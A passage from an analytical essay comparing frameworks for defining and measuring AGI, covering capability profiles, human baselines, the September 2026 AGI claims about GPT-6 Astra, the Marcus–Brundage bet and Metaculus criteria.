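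Hendrycks and colleagues do use that distinction, which greatly affects GPT-5's total. Working memory, long-term storage and long-term retrieval count as three of the ten abilities, so memory is worth 30 points, of which GPT-5 got eight. If memory counted as one ability out of eight, with equal weights, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to about 65%, while GPT-4's would rise only from 27% to 29%.

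### Tools that fill a gap

A system can sometimes compensate for a missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and give two main examples. Developers make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by putting large amounts of text into its context, the material it can take into account at once. They also connect models to search tools, partly because models often invent facts when they rely on stored knowledge.

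Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a long context is expensive and no substitute for memory in work that lasts days or weeks. If a model has a million-token context and its work generates 50,000 tokens an hour, the context will be full after 20 hours, about half a working week. The system will then have to condense or discard the oldest material. A person can draw on a year's experience in a job without rereading it all each morning.

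Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may be hard to separate. Testing the model without its tools also would not reliably show how the product performs. Burnell and colleagues point out that the human brain also has specialised parts.

They acknowledge the drawback that adding a tool raises the system's measured intelligence, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Some tools also change what a test measures. If a system can look up historical events online, a test of its memory for history becomes a test of its ability to search. Giving the human sample the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but the task still measures search rather than memory.

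Whether a profile shows a weakness can depend on what software the grader allows around the model. The AGI Society noted that GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when the surrounding software preserved its reasoning between moves. A grader would find a substantial weakness without that software and almost none with it.

Testing whole systems also makes it easier for a collection of narrow programs to look general. A company could put a speech recogniser, a calculator, an image classifier and a search engine behind one chat window. The bundle might do well on tasks that each test one ability, even though none of its parts could do another's job. It would be more likely to fail tasks that require several abilities at once, such as settling a dispute between colleagues after watching their meeting. This is a good reason to include problem solving and social cognition as separate faculties.

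A sensible rule would be to count a tool if the system has it for all its work and decides when to use it, and to exclude anything developers add for a particular test. A chatbot that saves notes about its users could then earn marks for memory. But for full marks, it should have to remember private information over several weeks and apply it without a reminder. One example from Hendrycks and colleagues is formatting a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week.

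### Choosing the people to compare with

The same AI performance can rank high or low depending on which people it is compared with. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, while Burnell and colleagues compare it with a broad sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Suppose 5% of that sample can program. An AI that programs worse than all of them but better than the other 95% would be at the 95th percentile of the whole sample, but at the bottom among those who can program.

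In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd points out that employers hire specialists for most jobs rather than randomly selected people. This makes skilled adults the right baseline for deciding whether AI could replace a workforce. Todd also reports that the 2025 update to the Levels of AGI paper still rated AI as "emerging", not yet "competent".

However, the skilled baseline uses different people for each task. A system has to match the median translator at translation, the median accountant at accounting and the median lawyer at contracts. Nobody could match the median specialist in most fields, so by this standard no individual human is "competent" in general. A system could therefore remain at "emerging" even if it had a wider range of skills than any person.

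Hendrycks and colleagues' baseline of a well-educated adult is closer to one person, but scoring 100% requires mastery of every area they test, and many graduates would fall short. They acknowledge that their examples are in English and reflect a particular culture. Their history examples include questions on the American civil rights movement and the Congress of Vienna, so an equally well-educated person from Vietnam might lose marks. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing attempts to measure AGI for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Testing their own sample of people would fix this, but doing so for ten faculties would be expensive, and they would have to repeat some of the work whenever the tasks changed.

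### Whether human breadth is the right target

These frameworks measure AI against people because people are the only agreed example of general intelligence. But a list of human abilities leaves out anything people can't do. Burnell and colleagues mention systems that perceive distance with lasers or generate images directly, and they expect later versions of their list to include new kinds of ability. Until then, a system could gain such abilities without any change in its profile.

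A human profile also gives poor warning of dangerous AI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including systems that could create a pandemic pathogen, attack a country's power grid or carry out AI research without human help. Any of these might have a large gap in its profile, since designing a pathogen, for example, doesn't require musical ability. Morris and colleagues add that the order in which a system gains abilities may matter. A system that learned advanced chemistry before sound ethical judgment could be more dangerous than a higher-scoring one that learned them in the reverse order.

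Treating the score as a target could also lead developers to work on the wrong things. The speed tests include reaction time and how quickly a system can draw circles with a mouse, and GPT-5 lost seven of the ten points for speed. A developer could raise its total from 57% to 64% by making it faster at simple tasks like these. Full marks for long-term memory storage would add only three points more than full marks for speed, but a model that could remember months of work could do many jobs that a faster GPT-5 couldn't.

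## Disputes over whether today's systems count as general

In September 2026, two of the AI industry's most prominent executives announced, within four days of each other, that AGI had arrived. Such an announcement can omit the list of tasks and the group of people to compare with, both of which a profile of abilities must specify. People who replied disagreed somewhat about what the systems could do, and much more about what "general" means.

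### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", but he did not formally declare that Astra was AGI. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In Thompson's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." A press account quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) says he described AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" that no longer triggered anything in a contract.

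Brockman's main argument, which 卜 summarises from the same interview in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型*, concerned computer use. Developers used to write a separate connector for each program they wanted an AI to operate, and many programs offered no way to connect. Astra can use ordinary software as a person does, so it can operate almost any program. Brockman also said that OpenAI's staff had written instructions showing models how to do things at the company, and that these made Astra worse because it found better methods by itself. If that is right, it is evidence of generality, since a narrow system needs more guidance for a new job, but outsiders have only Brockman's word for it.

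On 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived". It was his second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, and in the first he cited the popularity of AI agents. R&D World reports that he has also conceded that the odds of 100,000 of those agents building Nvidia were 0%. The concession suggests that Huang had a fairly modest idea of AGI in mind, but it doesn't contradict his claim, because 100,000 people chosen at random probably wouldn't build Nvidia either.

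### Comparing Astra with proposed tests

Neither executive gave a definition or a test, so the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, supplied some in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The paper compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950 and notes that none is generally accepted.

The evidence was strongest for work on a computer. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects. It also nearly finished the ARC-AGI-3 games with OpenAI's memory settings. The table compares five proposed tests with the evidence. The first two verdicts are the AGI Society's, and the rest follow from Astra's published results.

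| Proposed test | What the system has to do | Evidence for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Pass for a person in conversation | From earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace Test | Create something its designers can't account for | From earlier GPT models only |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | Direct |
| Nilsson's employment test | Do ordinary paid jobs acceptably | Partial, from tests of office and computer work |
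| Wozniak's coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's kitchen | None, and the test needs a robot |

Results from earlier models are weak evidence about a new one. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then say which was the person. Participants chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character, but only 36% of the time when it wasn't. Nobody can infer from these results how often people would choose Astra over a real person, with or without a character to play.

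Newer models also get worse at some things. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives Astra 61 on the firm's general index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better than Sol on long office tasks and invented fewer facts, but did worse on scientific programming, banking support and reasoning over long documents.

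Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues proposed the Lovelace Test in 2001, when programmers could usually trace a program's output to rules they had written. The developers of a large neural network can't fully explain most of what it produces, including its mistakes, so passing the test now shows little more than that a system is a neural network.

Crediting a model with the work of a better one is just as risky. Days after the two announcements, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society treats the proof as evidence about what OpenAI is developing and warns against attributing it to Astra. The distinction matters particularly for judging breadth, because a laboratory might have one model that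 proves theorems, another that runs an office and a third that controls a robot, but no single system that can do all three jobs.

### The case that AI is already general

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, argued in October 2023 that AGI was "already here". They noted that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do, across many subjects, languages and kinds of task. They compared these models to ENIAC, the general-purpose electronic computer of 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people could program it for almost any calculation, and later computers mainly did the same thing better.

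Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas has since added an argument about language. Some people who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess or compose music, so human language is a separate faculty. Language models have no clean division between language and reasoning. Agüera y Arcas calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters language can be asked to do an open-ended range of things, and can use other programs for what it does poorly.

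The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues made a related case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. They argue that general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no human has either, and that it need not resemble human intelligence. In their view, invented facts and odd mistakes show that AI is imperfect rather than narrow.

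This argument is a good reply to anyone who expects AGI to be flawless, but it is less helpful in deciding how much a general system can fail and still count as AGI. A low standard also has drawbacks. If AGI arrived in 2023, the term includes chatbots that couldn't reliably multiply, and most firms carried on as before after it arrived. People who accept that date can't also use "AGI" for what many forecasters mean by it, a system that can do nearly any job. Forecasters would then need another term, and the same dispute would arise over which systems it covers.

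### What critics find missing

Goertzel told Musser that Astra works faster than he does, which lets him get more done, but that it does nothing he couldn't do himself and lacks a creative spark. This is an odd argument against generality, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would pass nearly any test based on ordinary people. The objection makes more sense as a claim about originality, since a system might handle every known kind of problem without ever coming up with a worthwhile new idea.

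Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, objects to how the systems acquire and use their abilities. Bach argues that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power to answer simple questions. It would be more compact than a person, have read less and learn better. ARC Prize estimated that a human player's brain uses about 0.07 cents' worth of electricity per game, while Astra's best run cost about $340 per game. The run cost roughly 500,000 times as much, although the $340 also covers chips and buildings.

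Bach and Agüera y Arcas could agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is general. Agüera y Arcas judges a system by how much it can do, while Bach looks at how little material it needed to learn from. Most employers would side with Agüera y Arcas, since they rarely ask how much a job applicant had to read. Efficient learning matters more to them when a job changes and there is little material to learn from.

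In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) raises questions that tests could answer. He calls the model impressive and is pleased that it builds explicit rules for how a game works, an approach he has recommended for years. But nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust this ability was. Marcus expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

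Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, made a stronger prediction in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), saying "I'd eat my hat" if people didn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Walsh is very likely right, but one such failure would not do much to settle whether Astra is general. People fall for optical illusions that a simple program would get right, and nobody concludes that human intelligence is narrow. Repeated failures on tasks that require the same ability would be much stronger evidence against Astra's generality.

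### Rejecting generality as a goal

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, think both sides are arguing about the wrong thing. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they say that even people are not general. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player in history, yet it is easy to write a program that beats him. On their view, he only seems good because other people are so bad at chess. Humans evolved to do what survival required, and don't easily notice the tasks they can't learn.

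They want a definition of the field's goal to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they find that existing definitions of AGI fail these tests. Legg and Hutter's definition covers every environment a computer could simulate, which is too many for any system with limited resources. Hendrycks and colleagues use an educated adult as the standard, so their definition isn't really general. OpenAI's definition requires a list of economically valuable work, and that list never stops growing.

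Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. A brain, they argue, could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains don't have enough of any of them, so in practice people can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. That is true, but the fraction includes law, plumbing and quantum mechanics, which is the kind of breadth most people mean by "general".

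One argument for specialisation relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. For example, if every possible series of coin tosses is equally likely, every method of predicting the next toss will be right half the time on average. But real problems often have patterns. Summer follows spring, and verbs tend to follow subjects, so a method that looks for patterns can succeed in many fields. The theorem rules out a system that is best at every imaginable problem, but few people are trying to build one.

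The practical version of the argument is stronger. With a fixed budget, a system that only predicts protein structures should do so better than one that also has to fold laundry, because tasks can compete for a network's capacity. But tasks can also help each other when they share structure, which may be why general language models overtook specialised ones. Goldfeder and colleagues allow for this, adding that a general system might match the specialist if it specialises internally. That exception makes the claim hard to refute, since almost any successful generalist could be described as specialising internally.

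They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. Despite the paper's title, this goal is broader than most definitions of AGI, though it drops the requirement that a system can do everything at once. An evaluator would still have to choose the tasks for measuring speed, and they don't specify what makes a task useful.

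### Whether AGI is a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered another reason to drop the question. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. When the first bomb exploded, observers could see that it worked, and its military consequences followed within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisational change to limit the pace of AI's effects, and they see no level of AI capability that would have such sudden effects. Businesses therefore can't work out how to plan, or governments what to regulate, from a company's announcement of AGI.

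September 2026 provided a small test of this. Long-term interest rates should rise if traders expect explosive growth, but Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, describes a market that did not react to Huang's claim. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but it is equally consistent with traders thinking AGI would matter enormously and not believing Huang.

The argument is weakest for AI that does AI research. A laboratory can use a new model to help develop the next one without waiting for hospitals or courts to reorganise, so crossing a threshold there could have rapid effects. Even so, the important event would be the automation of research. Generality may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that, so the label "AGI" would still add little.

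### The Marcus–Brundage bet

A test is harder to reinterpret if both sides agreed to it beforehand. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published such an agreement on 30 December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and the two agree that AI able to do eight of them by the end of 2027 would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. They describe four tasks as ones to expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of human ability. The table assumes the list follows that order.

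| Task | Human equivalent |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about its plot and characters | Ordinary adult |
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts | Ordinary adult |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult |
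| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert |
| Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a description in plain language | Expert |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | The most proficient people |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | The most proficient people |
| Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries of Nobel calibre | The most proficient people |
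| Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | The most proficient people |

Marcus and Brundage wouldn't count ten separate systems, but they allow some tailoring, using around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible, even if no company has attempted it. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the result wouldn't depend on progress in hardware.

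The threshold of eight is so high that almost every human would fail to reach it. A system that did all the ordinary and expert tasks would score six, and would still need two of the tasks that only the most gifted people can do. If AI reaches eight, it will be hard to deny that it is general, but a score of six or seven would be no reason to call it narrow.

On the day Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. The Navier–Stokes result followed within days. Astra's part in it is good evidence that AI can do the last task, although the bet's clarified version requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The proof might persuade the judges on scientific discovery if they count mathematics as science and don't mind that a model other than Astra found it. ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the video-game task, but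 its games are much simpler than most commercial ones. The bet ends in more than a year.

Brundage risked $20,000 for charity against Marcus's $2,000, so he needs a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. In January 2025, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave him a 17% chance (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). They also gave a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of Marcus's tasks by 2030, so much of their doubt concerned the deadline and the hardest tasks.

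### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus also has two long-running questions on when someone will announce a "weakly general" AI and a "general" one. Each has four conditions.

| Area | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a text-based Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour test, with images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
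| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on a large multi-subject exam, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Mathematics and programming | Reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college-entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
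| Games and robotics | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Direct a robot to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions |

A single system has to meet all four conditions and be unified enough to explain, for example, how it solved an exam question. This requirement is meant to exclude bundles of specialised programs.

By February 2026, only the Atari condition for weakly general AI remained unmet, according to a post by Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school described by Blockchain News. The condition is a strange test of generality, since a specialised program called Go-Explore had got through all 24 rooms of the game by 2018, though it needed far more than 100 hours of play. A general model might meet the condition today if someone set up the test, but companies have little reason to spend money on a game from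 1984.

The stricter question is much further from being settled. Language models had passed 90% on its multi-subject exam by 2024. There is much less evidence that a system can meet the model car requirement, because nearly all of Astra's published results come from work on a computer and give little indication of how well it handles small parts. The question's Turing test is also far harder than the one GPT-4.5 passed, because two hours with a hostile judge give a machine many more chances to slip up.

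Fixed criteria go out of date in ways their designers can't foresee. The Loebner Prize, for example, has not run since 2019. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics in 2023, well above the required standard, but OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't check how many SAT papers it contained. Someone has to judge whether such a result counts, even though the criteria were supposed to remove the need for judgment.

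### Moving the goalposts

People who think AI is already general often accuse sceptics of changing the test whenever a machine passes it. Musser writes that after each advance, such as programs that won at chess and Go, the field did redraw the boundary between machine and human to keep the two apart.

The consultancy Forrester claims in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Marcus helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI but then shifted the debate to the ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. Marcus published the tasks ten months before that definition appeared, so the dates don't support the claim that he shifted the debate. Forrester is right about the difficulty of the tasks, though. Having two standards also lets a sceptic appeal to whichever one AI currently fails.

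Changing a test can be the right response to new evidence. Suppose that in 1990 an observer gave a generally intelligent machine a 0.9 probability of beating the world chess champion and a narrow machine a 0.1 probability. A win would then have a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of generality. In 1997 Deep Blue won by examining some 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing but play chess. The observer would then raise the probability for a narrow machine to 0.9, and the ratio would fall to 1. Dropping chess as a test was correct because a win was no longer evidence of generality.

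Dismissing a benchmark result because the system is narrow requires evidence that it is narrow. Anyone could confirm this for Deep Blue, which could not play draughts. But in Astra, the same model that learned the ARC-AGI-3 games can also format a contract and draft a tax return, so a sceptic who dismisses its ARC-AGI-3 result needs a different reason.

Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol under identical conditions, but it scored no higher than Sol on Artificial Analysis's general index. If the ARC-AGI-3 games measured a broad ability to learn, such a large gain should have shown up in at least part of the index. The index may not have been sensitive enough to detect it, and Artificial Analysis replaced it with a harder version the next day. Still, the mismatch is a reason to think the games measure something narrower than their designers hoped, and it doesn't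 depend on believing that machines can't be intelligent.

Definitions of AGI can also become easier to meet. OpenAI's charter set a demanding economic standard, and the company's president now describes AGI as a spiritual concept. Forrester commendably published its criteria in August 2025, before it declared that AGI had arrived. However, its "competent AGI" only has to work "within a specific domain" and "under close supervision". That is close to the usual description of narrow AI, so the criteria don't set a standard for generality, even though Forrester published them early.

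### Facts, definitions and commercial interests

Some of these disputes are about facts that more testing would settle, such as how reliable Astra is on open-ended work, how well its skill at games carries over to other tasks, and whether it was the "generational leap" that Brockman described.

Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five of its numbers had changed, TNW reports. The rate at which Astra invented facts went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score for a rival, Claude Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. News reports, including TNW's, also compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different software.

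No amount of testing would resolve certain other disagreements. Agüera y Arcas, Bach and Goertzel could watch the same model do the same work and still disagree about whether to call it AGI, because they care about different things. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, sees the same problem in OpenAI's description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". She asks which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools. She also objects that OpenAI's phrase "economically valuable work" reflects what labour markets happen to reward, so the threshold for intelligence would shift with wages and regulation.

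Commercial interest affects which definition people choose and when they announce that a system meets it. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models, and OpenAI is one of its major partners. OpenAI's launch post quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling Astra "the best model we've ever tested", but ARC Prize added in its own article that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

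The critics have interests too. LeCun left Meta to start a company developing world models, systems that predict how their surroundings will change, and the paper he co-wrote recommends that approach. Marcus has built a large readership as a sceptic. Forrester sells advice on AI and ends its article by inviting clients to book a session.

This affects how much anyone's statements are worth as evidence, though it doesn't make them wrong. While OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft still gave AGI legal consequences, declaring AGI could have led to a costly dispute, so OpenAI would have had a reason to be sure of its case. By September 2026 a declaration carried no such risk and brought a good deal of publicity. An executive who sells AI might well declare AGI whether or not the system is general, so the declaration is very weak evidence that it is.
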